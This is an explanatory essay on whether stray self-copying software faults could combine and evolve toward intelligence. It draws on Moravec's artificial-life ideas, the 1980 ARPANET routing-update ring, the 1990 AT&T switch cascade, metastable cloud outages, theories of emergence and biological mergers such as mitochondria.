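# Whether Self-Replicating Software Faults Can Combine into New Entities, and What That Implies for Machine Intelligence

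## Moravec's suggestion and the terms it needs

Computer viruses and worms copy themselves because people wrote them to do so. A virus attaches itself to other programs, while a worm travels on its own. A more speculative idea is that self-copying could also start by accident. Errors and stray pieces of code in a computer network might copy themselves, combine, evolve, and perhaps one day think. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented one version of this idea to a general audience in *Mind Children* (1988), when a new field called artificial life had begun to study lifelike processes in computers and other non-biological materials.

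### The book and the workshop

*Mind Children* is mostly about robots. Its central thesis is that human culture has become a second system of heredity, stored in brains, libraries and computers instead of genes. Moravec expected machines to eventually learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help. He called that moment a "genetic takeover" because culture could then evolve without the biology that had carried it. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a long review for the New Yorker, discussed robot vision, factories in the asteroid belt and the transfer of human minds into machines, but not the part of the book about software.

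According to a reader's summary of his book on LibraryThing, Moravec described a breakdown of the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, in which a spontaneous error in one piece of data spread through the whole network. He also asked how data objects might evolve once they could duplicate and split into species. He expected this "wildlife", as he called it, to reproduce sexually, because mixing the parents' material is the best way to produce the variety needed to fill many niches.

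The reader's summary describes an accident that spreads and a population that evolves, but it doesn't mention stray code assembling itself into a mind. It is safer to treat the full chain from loose code to thought as an extension of the wildlife idea than as a thesis Moravec set out in those words.

Moravec's talk at the first artificial life workshop, held at Los Alamos in September 1987, suggests the same conclusion. Christopher Langton organised the workshop around the premise, described in his 1988 account, that life is a process with its own "bio-logic", which someone could in principle lift out of its molecules and run in a computer. According to Yaeger (1987), *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, written for colleagues at Apple, Moravec instead moved from cultural evolution and robot experiments to the question of when computers would reach human-level intelligence.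 He estimated 20 to 50 years, depending on whether one wanted it in a supercomputer or a personal machine. Yaeger's notes do not mention stray code. The talk became a chapter in the workshop's proceedings, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989).

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explained the estimate of the brain's computing power behind his forecast. He started with the retina, which has about a million outgoing nerve fibres, each carrying about ten results a second. A vision program of the time needed at least 100 instructions per result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second, about a million times the power of a typical desk computer.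 By that estimate, a wild program with a human-sized mind would have needed about a million desk computers in 1989. A single graphics processor now exceeds 10 trillion operations a second, so raw speed no longer rules the idea out, but it is still unclear where the software would come from.

In the article, Moravec himself expected intelligent machines to come from engineering. Robot builders would add abilities a few at a time, in the order animals acquired them, and human intelligence would let the builders take bigger steps than the "awesomely patient, but blind" process of Darwinian evolution. His later *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes programs living wild in a network, but they are already at least as clever as people when the story begins. They compete for memory and computing time, and those that cannot support themselves shrink, disappear or merge with others.

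Others in the field were more willing to rely on evolution. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described believers in artificial life who pointed to small pieces of software already spreading through personal computers and mainframes, and insisted that these would evolve into complex and powerful creatures, as biological life had. The stray-code idea expresses the same hope or fear, and whether it is reasonable depends a good deal on how its terms are defined.

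### Programs, data and faults

A computer's memory holds numbers, each stored as a row of ones and zeros called bits. A program is a series of numbers that the processor treats as instructions. Data are the numbers those instructions work on. The same number can be an instruction or data, depending on how the processor uses it.

A fault is an unintended error in hardware, data or program that makes a system behave wrongly. For example, the eight bits 00000101 stand for 5. If a stray electrical charge flips one of them, they can become 01000101, which stands for 69. If the number was an entry in a table of distances, the program continues with a wrong distance. If it was an instruction, the processor performs a different operation, or stops because no operation has that number. A programmer's mistake is also a fault, even though no bit has flipped.

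Programs usually stop working when changed at random. This brittleness is the most obvious reason to doubt that errors could build anything. The great majority of faults do not persist, because the machine crashes or the next calculation overwrites the faulty value.

### Replicators, and what evolution requires

A replicator is a pattern that causes copies of itself to be made, whether or not it contains the copying machinery. A chain letter is a replicator because its text persuades people to copy it. Those people are its host machinery. For a pattern in a computer, the host machinery is the hardware and software that copies it.

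This definition has to include some very simple things, because a fault that spreads will rarely contain a working copying routine. A self-propagating fault is a fault whose effects make other machines reproduce it. A bug that a manufacturer ships in a million phones doesn't qualify, because the bug didn't cause the copying. A power failure that spreads as each failed line overloads the next doesn't qualify either, because no pattern passes from line to line.

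Evolution requires heredity, variation and selection together, so replication alone is not enough. Heredity means that copies resemble what they came from. Variation means that some copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Selection means that some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ, without anyone having to choose them. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes an experiment with self-replicating programs in which processor time serves as energy and memory as raw material. Both are limited, mutation keeps producing new forms, and the forms that get more processor time and memory become more common.

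Selection can make a rare program common even when its advantage is small. Suppose a memory is full of replicating programs, and one variant leaves 1.1 copies for every copy an ordinary program leaves. The ratio of variant to ordinary programs then grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. If the variant starts as one program in a million, it fills half the memory after about 145 rounds, because 1.1 to the power of 145 is roughly a million.

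When copying is unreliable, the variant's spread depends on Q, the share of its copies that are exact. If a miscopied variant loses its advantage, the variant can spread from a small start only while 1.1 × Q is greater than 1, so at least 91 percent of its copies must be exact. For a program 100 bytes long, this requires fewer than about one copying error per thousand bytes. Above that rate, errors destroy the improvement faster than selection can multiply it. If copying is perfect, the memory fills with identical programs and nothing further happens. If all variants reproduce equally well, their numbers change only by chance.

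A self-propagating fault can therefore replicate well and still be unable to evolve. This may be because only one form of it can spread, or because every change to it either has no effect on its spread or stops it from spreading.

### Three meanings of "combine"

In discussions of stray code, "combine" is used for three different events, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

*Joining* happens when two pieces of code become one program. The standard example is the computer virus, which Cohen (1987) defines as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. After infection, one file contains both the original program and the virus's code.

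*Interaction* happens when pieces affect each other but stay separate. Suppose two people on holiday both set up automatic e-mail replies, and neither mail program has a safeguard against answering other automatic replies. One message between the accounts starts an exchange that goes on until somebody stops it. Neither program would show an error if it ran alone.

*Exchange*, also called recombination, happens when pieces swap parts. For example, if the programs ABCD and WXYZ are each cut in the middle and swap ends, the results are ABYZ and WXCD. In biology, exchange occurs in sexual reproduction and in the transfer of genes between bacteria.

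Moravec's remark about sexual reproduction refers to exchange, an idea that had respectable support at Los Alamos. John Holland, who developed the genetic algorithm (a method that breeds candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the better ones), compared recombination with mutation mathematically. By Yaeger's account, recombination contributed most to finding good solutions and mutation mainly protected the population against dead ends, at least for some distributions of good solutions among the possible ones. That qualification matters for code because swapping halves is useful when a half that worked in one program has a fair chance of working in another. In ordinary software, the second half of a program generally relies on data the first half has stored at particular places in memory, so ABYZ is unlikely to work.

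### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the route from a stray error to a mind has five steps.

1. Faults can copy themselves.
2. Separate pieces of code can combine without a designer.
3. The combination can have properties its parts lack.
4. Selection keeps and improves what reproduces.
5. Such improvement can reach intelligence.

Faults almost never copy themselves in the literal sense, because host machinery does the copying. A fault can still be called self-replicating if it causes the copying and each copy can cause more. It doesn't matter that engineers designed the host machinery, since biological viruses also depend on cells they did not build, and they still evolve. Because of this dependence, however, a fault can vary only in ways that the machinery will still accept and pass on.

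Combination without a designer is harder to arrange in a computer than in a test tube. Molecules in a liquid collide constantly and some stick together, but programs do not collide, and modern operating systems keep them from interfering with one another by giving each its own region of memory. Narendra Goel showed the workshop a model in which the parts of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, assembled themselves from energy considerations alone, then punched a hole in a simulated cell membrane and inserted their "DNA". But those parts represented real viral components, which natural selection had already fitted to one another, and stray pieces of code have not been through that selection.

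An emergent property is a property of a whole that none of its parts has alone. Such properties are easy to produce, as the two automatic replies show by generating endless traffic, but the argument requires one that affects reproduction. Stuart Kauffman's talk at Los Alamos offered the most encouraging model, in which a set of molecules sustains itself because its members speed up one another's formation in a closed loop. Kauffman concluded that such loops should be common in chemistry. Whether something similar is true of software fragments depends on how easily one fragment can help produce another.

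The claim about selection is that it keeps what reproduces well and goes on improving things. The first part follows almost from arithmetic, as the example of the 1.1 variant shows, but the second does not. Researchers call evolution open-ended when it keeps producing new and more complex adaptations instead of levelling off. Yaeger noted that participants at the 1987 workshop voiced the need for an open-ended system, but none of them could suggest one. David Jefferson's simulated foxes and rabbits could evolve, but only through selection among genes that a programmer had specified beforehand. The biologist Richard Dawkins showed drawings of creatures that had evolved on a Macintosh and said that he had pretty much exhausted the approach.

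George Dyson, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), and the novelist Vernor Vinge approached the step to intelligence in different ways. That step requires two assumptions. The first is that a mind can consist of computation. Leithauser complained that Moravec took this for granted and passed over a fertile controversy, though he thought most experts would probably side with Moravec. The second assumption, which looks weaker, is that being intelligent helps a program leave more copies. Among programs that compete for memory, a shorter one that copies itself faster may well beat a cleverer one.

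### Three claims, and two kinds of accident

Defenders and critics of the stray-code idea often have different claims in mind. The weak claim is that faults can gain some new property, by combining or otherwise. The middle claim is that an evolving entity can arise from them, and the strong claim is that a mind can.

A single well-documented case would establish the weak claim. The middle claim requires faults that copy themselves, with variation for selection to act on. It does not strictly require combination, because a lone self-propagating fault could evolve through copying errors if enough of its variants still spread. Combination would speed up that evolution and widen the range of what it could produce, by bringing together parts that arose separately. The strong claim requires everything the middle claim does, plus open-ended improvement and a reason for that improvement to lead towards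 intelligence, so evidence for the weak claim hardly supports it.

The evidence also differs in what happened by accident. An accidental *origin* means that a replicator appeared without anyone writing one. In accidental *change*, errors alter a replicator that somebody wrote. Ray's digital organisms mutate by chance, but Ray built their ancestor, so his results are evidence about selection, not about whether copying can begin unaided. A virus that spreads exactly as its author intended involves neither kind of accident.

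Fiction has blurred the same line. Peter Watts's novel *Maelstrom* (2001) fills a future internet with programs that breed, hunt and split into species, but people gave the code its genes. In *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn* (2024), Watts was a little surprised that nothing similar had happened yet, though he granted that people who write malware generally want to keep it under control. He added that it had never occurred to him that code might learn to breed on its own.

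## Faults that copied themselves across networks

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET was unusable for several hours while three versions of one short message kept replacing one another in nearly every machine that carried its traffic. This is probably the breakdown Moravec had in mind. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains it in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic. Rosen worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that programmed those machines and ran the network's control centre.

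### How the ARPANET copied its messages

These machines, the network's nodes, did the job of modern routers. There were about 60 in 1975 and about 90 by 1982, according to *The ARPANET IMP Program* (The IMP Software Guys, 2013), a history by people who wrote the nodes' software.

To choose good routes, a node needed information about the state of lines all over the network. Every node therefore issued a short routing update, between one and twelve times a minute, that listed its working lines and the average delay on each. In a process called flooding, the node sent the update to its neighbours, they sent it to all of theirs, and it reached almost every node within about a tenth of a second.

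A node also sent each new update back to the neighbour it came from, and that copy served as a receipt. If no receipt arrived within about a tenth of a second, the sender tried again. It rebuilt the message from contents kept in tables instead of storing the original for resending.

So the network copied every routing update, healthy or not, and the copying stopped only because of a sequence number. Each node numbered its own updates from 0 to 63, the range that six bits allow, and then started again at 0. Other nodes remembered the last number they had accepted from it, and they accepted and forwarded a new update only if its number counted as later. Since the numbers wrap round, "later" could not simply mean "larger": update 2 comes after update 62. The rule was:

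- the larger number is later if the difference is 32 or less;
- the smaller number is later if the difference is more than 32, because the count has presumably wrapped round.

This works as long as old updates disappear quickly. A node sending twelve updates a minute takes more than two and a half minutes to advance its count by 32, while flooding finishes in a fraction of a second, so two updates half a cycle apart should never be in the network at the same time.

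### Three updates in a ring

The first sign of trouble in 1980 was that hardly any node could communicate reliably with any other. BBN's staff dialled into nodes around the country and found the machines running but their lines down. They restarted several nodes in their own building. Each worked well until they reconnected it to the network, when its neighbours sent it the bad updates again and the same symptoms returned.

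Copies of the nodes' memory showed almost all the message space full of routing updates waiting to be processed. The nodes were so busy with these updates that they had no room to receive the short greetings neighbours used to test a line, so they declared working lines dead. All the waiting updates came from node 50, which had malfunctioned just before the collapse and was off the network throughout it. Their numbers repeated in the queue in a fixed order: 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44, and so on.

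The rule for "later" explains the order.

| Updates compared | Difference | Which counts as later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 40 | 32 | 40 |
| 40 and 44 | 4 | 44 |
| 44 and 8 | 36 | 8, as if the count had wrapped round |

Each of the three updates replaces one of the others and is replaced by the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. A node holding 8 accepts 40 and forwards it to all its neighbours, then does the same with 44, and then with 8 again. Each time a node accepts an update, it sends new copies on every line, so the copies never run out.

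Only the three updates together could circulate indefinitely. A single update would have died out, because a node that has accepted update 44 discards any further copy of 44 as no later than the one it has. Any two would also have died out, because one of the pair always counts as later than the other. With 40 and 44, a node might accept 40 and then 44, but it could never go back, so a network of 80 nodes would stop after at most 160 acceptances. The protocol did let a node accept any number from a source after a minute without a later update, but by then there would have been no old copies left to accept.

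How could they exist at the same time? Rosen's team first wondered whether node 50's clock was running ten or a hundred times too fast. Then they wrote the numbers in binary:

- 44 is 101100
- 40 is 101000
- 8 is 001000

Each number differs from the one above it by a single lost 1, and the updates were otherwise identical. Rosen concluded that there had been only one real update, number 44, and that a faulty node had rebuilt it from its tables at least twice with a damaged number. Node 29, a neighbour of node 50, was dropping bits at the time. The original could instead have been number 8, with bits added, but nodes lost bits more often than they added them.

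To guard against this, each update carried a checksum, a total computed from its contents, which let the receiver detect a change in transit. But if the tables were already wrong, the rebuilt message carried a correct checksum for the wrong number. Checking the tables at every use would have taken up scarce memory or processor time, and BBN had decided this was not justified for a problem expected about once a year. The nodes also had hardware that could detect a lost bit, but BBN had switched it off because it raised too many false alarms, and each alarm stopped the machine until somebody visited the site.

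In binary, 44 has ones worth 32, 8 and 4. A node can lose two of them, one after the other, in six different orders, and four of those orders produce a ring. The other two, which leave the 32 in place, are harmless. The accident was still rare because it required two memory errors in the same number, with a retransmission after each.

BBN's staff needed no more than an hour to find a cure, which was to patch every node to ignore updates from node 50. Distributing a patch normally took minutes, but here it took several hours, because the control centre could reach the nodes only through the network that had failed. Restarting all the nodes at the same moment would also have worked, and instantly. (Motherboard's later retelling has operators restarting every node by hand, which is not what Rosen describes.)

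For the longer term, Rosen proposed changing "32 or less" to "less than 32". Updates 8 and 40 differ by exactly 32, so neither would then count as later. Update 44 would still replace 40, and 8 would still replace 44, but nothing would replace 8, so the copying would stop.

The amended rule still permits other rings, such as 0, 21 and 42, but losing two bits in succession can no longer produce one. The steps round a ring must add up to 64, and the new rule allows no step above 31. Each lost bit makes a step equal to its value, so the two losses can cover at most 16 plus 8, or 24. The remaining step would be at least 40, which is over the limit. Rosen described the change as a fix for this particular problem and offered no guarantee against related ones.

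### The ring as a replicator

The collapse establishes the weak claim, that faults can gain a new property by interacting. The three updates never merged or swapped parts, yet together they could keep the network copying them without limit, which none of them could do alone. This property also affects reproduction, as the argument from stray code to evolving code requires.

It also shows that faults can copy themselves, if copying can rely on the host's machinery. The updates contained no instructions, only a list of delays and a number, and the nodes did all the copying. But the fault was self-propagating, since the pattern kept spreading without its source. Node 50 was off the network, yet the pattern took over a restarted machine as soon as somebody reconnected one. Its origin was only partly accidental, because node 50 produced one update in the ordinary way and memory errors turned it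 into three.

The fault did not evolve, though it had enough time. Even if congestion had slowed the cycle to one round a second, four hours would have allowed 14,400 rounds. Copying was also accurate, since the checksums caught most errors in transit. But the only variation came from two bit errors, and the memory copies showed no fourth number.

A fourth update could have joined the ring. If a node had lost the remaining 1 bit in update 8, it would have produced update 0. Under the old rule, 0 replaces 44 and 8 replaces 0, so the ring would have had four members. But it's hard to see what such a variant could gain. Nodes forwarded every accepted update in the same way, whatever delays it listed, and each number that replaced one member of the ring was itself replaced by another. The ring could persist and perhaps change, but with only 64 numbers to try, selection could not have built on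 even a slight advantage for some combination.

### Nodes that seemed to be the best route to everywhere

An earlier ARPANET failure spread false information more directly. Retellings disagree about where and when it happened. The best evidence is *Software checksumming in the IMP and network reliability* (McQuillan, 1973), a note that BBN circulated to the people who ran computers on the network. McQuillan wrote that BBN discovered the problem in 1971, at the Harvard node. The node had faulty memory and sometimes sent routing messages consisting entirely of zeros. Neighbouring nodes treated these as a report of zero delay to every destination, so Harvard appeared to be the best route to everywhere, and the network fell into chaos as the information spread.

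Two of the network's pioneers remember the fault similarly. Crocker (2024), in *early networking*, recalled a memory failure at Harvard and a distance of zero to all nodes. Cerf (2023), in *Somebody probably asked before*, recalled a node "zero hops" from all the others, and put a question mark after Harvard. *Journal of the Plague Years*, a popular account, places the failure in Los Angeles in 1972 and describes the node as reporting a negative delivery cost, without giving a source. That may be a garbled version of the Harvard story or a separate incident. Harvard and zero delay are the safer version because McQuillan was writing within about two years of the fault, at the company that dealt with it.

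BBN responded by adding a checksum to routing messages, but a similar failure occurred in early 1973, when a single broken instruction in one node's routing program filled its messages with random data. The node computed correct checksums for this data, and the network could do no useful work until the node stopped. McQuillan describes one such failure, while *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network* (Heart, 1973), BBN's quarterly report for the period, mentions two.

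These faults were weaker replicators than the ring of 1980. Under the routing scheme of the early 1970s, each node calculated its own delays from its neighbours' figures and passed on the result. A false zero at Harvard would have become a small false number at the next node and a larger one further away, so the error's consequences spread rather than copies of it. Stopping the faulty node ended the disruption in the 1973 failures, whereas the 1980 disruption continued after its source was gone. The same weakness reappeared on the early internet. Haverty, a BBN veteran, recalled in *Failures of the early Internet* (2024) that a simple bug could make a router advertise itself as the best route to everywhere, and that the resulting flood of traffic sometimes prevented engineers from connecting to the router to fix it.

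From May 1973, as a result of one of BBN's repairs, an ARPANET node checked its routing code before running it. If the code had changed, the node requested a fresh copy of its program from a neighbour. This matters for the idea of stray programs because it meant the network could copy programs as well as messages. In principle, a node with a damaged program could have passed the damage on, provided the program still worked well enough to answer the request. Neither McQuillan nor Rosen reports such a case.

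### The telephone failure of January 1990

On 15 January 1990, about half of the long-distance calls on AT&T's network failed to connect for much of the afternoon and night (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, New York Times). AT&T traced the failure to a minor hardware problem in a New York switch at about 2:30 p.m., in a technical explanation that Kemp passed on to an online telecommunications digest (Kemp, 1990, *AT&T Crash Statement*).

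The switch responded correctly. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds, signalled the connected switches to send it none, and then resumed work. Its first new call signalled to each neighbouring switch that New York was available again, and the neighbour began to update its records. A software flaw left the processor making the update vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged some of its data, and the processor went out of service to reset itself. A duplicate processor took over, but a second closely spaced pair of calls could disable that one too.

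The neighbour was now in the position New York had been in. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reproduces an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, who called what followed "a chain reaction". To avoid spreading the problem, the affected switch shut itself down and announced that it was out of service. It then reset itself, came back and started sending calls, which made the switches connected to it shut down and reset too.

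Traffic that day was lighter than on a normal Monday, so the network did not fail from overload. Ordinary calls kept producing the closely spaced pairs of signalling messages, and the failures continued until engineers reduced the number of messages. They cleared the last link at 11:30 that night, nine hours after the failures began. A hacker told journalists that he and some friends had been inside the New York switch at the time, but AT&T reproduced the failure in its laboratory, so it was much more likely an accident.

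AT&T had installed the bug in all 114 switches with a software update in December, so the bug itself did not replicate. The calls that triggered it carried no damaged data. The condition that spread from switch to switch was being out of service and about to return. A switch that had gone down for a different reason would have come back in the same way and caused the same trouble.

The 1990 telephone failure involved no heredity, because a resetting switch passed on no detail of its own failure. In this respect it resembled a spreading power cut more than the ARPANET collapse, in which a corrupted routing update carried its particular number to the next node.

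### Failures that outlast their trigger

Engineers now call a failure *metastable* if it continues after its trigger is gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes the concept to Bronson and colleagues, who held that such a failure needs both a trigger, such as a sudden rise in traffic, and a feedback loop that keeps the system in its bad state.

A common example is the retry storm. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work on the machine cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests now go unanswered, the clients send them again, and the load rises to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests still arrive each second, so the clients keep retrying. If each request arrives twice, the server can catch up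 only when new requests fall below 500 a second, although it handled 700 before the interference.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which a server's queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had dropped. In this state, the server does almost no useful work because it spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Such failures are rare, but they account for a good share of large outages. Huang and colleagues count 4 among 15 major outages at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services over a decade.

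Some metastable failures involve no overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces them to combinations of systems that are each self-stabilising, meaning that each returns to a good state and stays there if left alone. A heater that switches on below 22 degrees is stable by itself, and so is a cooler that switches on above 20, but in the same room they can run against each other forever. The ARPANET ring has a similar structure, since any two of its updates settle down but all three together do not.

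A retry storm can persist without heredity. It does involve copying, because a client whose request fails sends the same request again, but each client repeats only its own requests and never passes on another client's. Delay does spread from client to client, but one delay differs little from another, so there is little variation to inherit.

A recent AWS outage shows how little a failure may preserve as it spreads. On 19 and 20 October 2025, trouble with a database service called DynamoDB affected most AWS services in Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025). It began with two automatic programs that maintained the database's internet addresses. According to *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one was running late and installed an old list of addresses over a newer one. The other then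 deleted the old list as part of its routine cleaning, which left no addresses. Here too, each program's action was sensible by itself, and the order of the actions caused the failure.

According to a timetable that Feng, a software developer, summarised from AWS's official post-mortem, the database trouble lasted from 23:48 to 02:40 Pacific time. But new virtual machines failed to start until 10:36, and the load balancers that distribute traffic among servers had connection errors until 14:09, more than eleven hours after the database had recovered. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* lists better handling of metastable failures among the lessons AWS is still working on. The timetable alone doesn't prove that a feedback loop sustained each phase, but it does show that the failure changed form as it moved, from missing addresses to machines that failed to start and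 then to failed health checks, so there was no single pattern to copy.

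## What a new property is, and how far biology is a guide

Together, the three routing updates of 1980 had a property that none of them had alone. By that standard, almost everything made of parts has emergent properties. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. The third premise of the stray-code argument, that a combination can have properties its parts lack, is therefore true but barely informative without a narrower definition of a new property.

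### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) proposed a narrower definition that suits computers well. A large-scale state of a system is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step.

His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. After watching one cycle, anyone can say where it will be a million steps later. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads untidily and throws off gliders. Will it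 grow forever? Bedau knew of no way to find out except to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

Bedau's definition does not depend on human limits, since a being that could calculate at any speed would still have to go through the steps of the simulation. The definition also allows for chance events, which it counts as external conditions, so a bit that flips in a computer's memory is one more input to the simulation.

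In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that to count as emergent, a large-scale pattern must be compressible as well as require simulation. A pattern is compressible if some description of it is shorter than a full record. A memory full of copies of one program easily meets this condition, but one full of random numbers does not.

Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for facts about a whole that are unexpected given the rules for its parts. He borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users. The limit results from the whole design, and no programmer had to choose the number.

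*Strong emergence* is far more demanding, because it requires that nobody could deduce the property from facts about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what it is like to see red, so extra laws of nature must connect physical states with experience. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its recent defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old.

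The stray-code argument needs only weak emergence for everything up to and including intelligent behaviour. Whatever programs do in a network follows from their instructions, their data and any accidents, and Chalmers counts the evolution of intelligence among the things that can be deduced from lower-level facts, though perhaps with great difficulty. Strong emergence matters only if "think" means "have experiences" and Chalmers is right that experience is strongly emergent. Even then, his laws would connect experience with a system's present state, so a mind that began by accident would be no less capable of experience than a designed one.

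The third premise is therefore of little use to its defenders, and sceptics gain little by attacking it. The computer designer Danny Hillis, in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), complained that the concept of emergence neither helps us build a thinking system nor explains why one would work. The ring of 1980 isn't emergent by Bedau's test, since three comparisons are enough to derive its endless cycle, but it still brought down a network. Biology provides the best evidence that a combination can gain a property that helps it reproduce and improve.

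### Three combinations in living things

Mitochondria are the small bodies inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi that release most of the energy in food. They descend from free-living bacteria. Between 1.5 and 2 billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside a larger cell, though biologists still argue about how it got in. The bacterium could use oxygen to get much more energy out of food than its host could, and the host provided the food. Both continued to divide, so the host's daughter cells inherited bacteria as well as genes.

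Over many generations, copies of the bacterium's genes ended up in the host's own DNA. Once the host could make a protein and deliver it to the bacterium, the bacterium could lose its own gene for that protein without harm. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes and depend on more than a thousand proteins that the rest of the cell makes. Biologists use the term *symbiogenesis* for such a merger, in which two interacting organisms become one that reproduces as a unit.

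Gene transfer between bacteria is a case of exchange. Bacteria reproduce by splitting, but they can also pick up loose DNA from dead cells, receive it from a virus that has carried it out of a previous host, or get it directly from a neighbour. Direct transfer usually involves a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA separate from the main chromosome:

1. Genes on the plasmid produce a thread that attaches to another bacterium and draws it close.
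2. An enzyme cuts one of the ring's two strands and feeds it across.
3. Each cell builds the strand it is missing, so both now have a complete plasmid.

If the plasmid includes a gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, the recipient becomes resistant in one step, without having to evolve the enzyme itself. In the 1950s, doctors in Japan found dysentery bacteria that resisted several antibiotics at once, and researchers there showed that ordinary gut bacteria could pass on all of these resistances together.

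The self-sustaining molecules that Kauffman described at Los Alamos are a case of interaction. Suppose that A and B are plentiful, that the chain AB forms quickly only when BA is present, and that BA forms quickly only when AB is present. Each chain is a catalyst for the other, which means that it speeds up the reaction that forms the other without being used up in it. Neither chain speeds up its own formation, but once both exist, each keeps up the supply of the other. Kauffman called a larger group of this type an *autocatalytic set*.

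He expects such sets to be common because allowing longer chains greatly increases the number of possible reactions. There are 2,046 different chains of A and B up to 10 units long, and 16,388 reactions that make them by joining two shorter pieces. For chains up to 20 units long, there are about 2.1 million chains and 37.7 million such reactions. If any chain has a one in 20 million chance of catalysing any particular reaction, a typical chain catalyses nothing in the smaller collection but about two reactions in the larger one, which is enough to make closed loops very likely.

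This argument depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed chance, which gives every molecule more abilities simply because there are more reactions around it. Chemists have built small cooperative sets from pieces of RNA, a relative of DNA, but they cut those pieces from a molecule that already worked as a catalyst. Researchers also dispute whether such sets can evolve very far, because a set that can exist in only a few forms has little variation to pass on.

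Hillis's essay describes the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that life began as a self-sustaining chemistry and later merged with genetic molecules. In this account, the first living things were droplets that absorbed material, grew and split, but had no genes. Parasitic genetic molecules later infected the droplets and used their chemistry to reproduce, and the two eventually came to depend on each other. The proposal is speculative, but if it is right, replicators of entirely different types can merge.

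### Working parts and a shared code

Most of the ingredients in these combinations could already do something useful before they combined. The ancestor of mitochondria already used oxygen and divided, and a resistance gene that reaches a new bacterium has already protected another. Kauffman's random chains are the exception, and they are the least well supported of the three cases.

Computers contain an enormous amount of working code, and a fragment of a good program might still sort a list or copy a block of memory. In that respect, stray code is a better starting material than random molecules. But programmers selected that code because it was useful to people, and very little of it reproduces. A sorting routine would lack the complete system of reproduction that the bacterium brought to its merger, and a damaged number in a routing table is not a working part at all.

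The ingredients also need a shared code. Almost all organisms read DNA the same way, three letters at a time, with each triplet standing for a particular building block of protein or for "stop". A gene from one species of bacterium therefore produces the same enzyme in another. In human mitochondria, however, the triplet UGA stands for a building block called tryptophan, while in the rest of the cell it means "stop". A mitochondrial gene that moved into the main DNA today would usually produce a protein that is too short.

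Processors of the same family also share a common code, so one program can run on hundreds of millions of machines. But moving a piece of code usually breaks its references to particular places in memory, as with the swapped halves of ABCD and WXYZ. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, contrasted this with chemistry, where a molecule can find its partner through matching shapes on their surfaces, without needing the partner's coordinates.

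In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), Harrand, Allier and colleagues inserted statements at random places in six widely used Java programs. To give the moved code a chance of working, they took each statement from the same program and chose only statements with suitable types of data. They also renamed the variables to match the new surroundings, which an accident would not do. Even so, about 45 percent of all their altered programs, including some with deletions, would not compile, meaning that the computer could not translate them into a form it could run.

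### How much random change a program survives

Biological parts also tolerate a lot of change, and programmers commonly complain that software does not. In his *Discover* column *Jaron's World*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2007) argued that most software "stinks" and that its designers should learn from robots and bacteria. Ray argued more precisely that working programs are extremely rare among possible programs, and that a random change to real machine code almost certainly breaks it.

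Ray suspected the size of the vocabulary was part of the problem. DNA has 64 triplets, which stand for 20 amino acids, so a random substitution often gives the same amino acid. A machine instruction is typically 16 to 32 bits long, which allows tens of thousands to billions of patterns. Most of this variety comes from numbers inside the instructions, such as the address a program should jump to. Ray thought a random swap among 64 meaningful triplets was more likely to produce something sensible than one among billions of patterns, though he admitted he had no data to support this.

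Ray designed a language without those numbers for his own experiment, Tierra. It had 32 instructions, one for every pattern of five bits, and a program jumped to another section of code by searching for a matching pattern of instructions, much as molecules do. The processor skipped instructions that made no sense instead of crashing. Programs in this language evolved, so brittleness is a property of particular languages rather than of computation in general. Ray acknowledged that he had not learned which features of the language mattered, because he had tried only one language and it had worked. In later tests, programs in three other languages evolved to different degrees.

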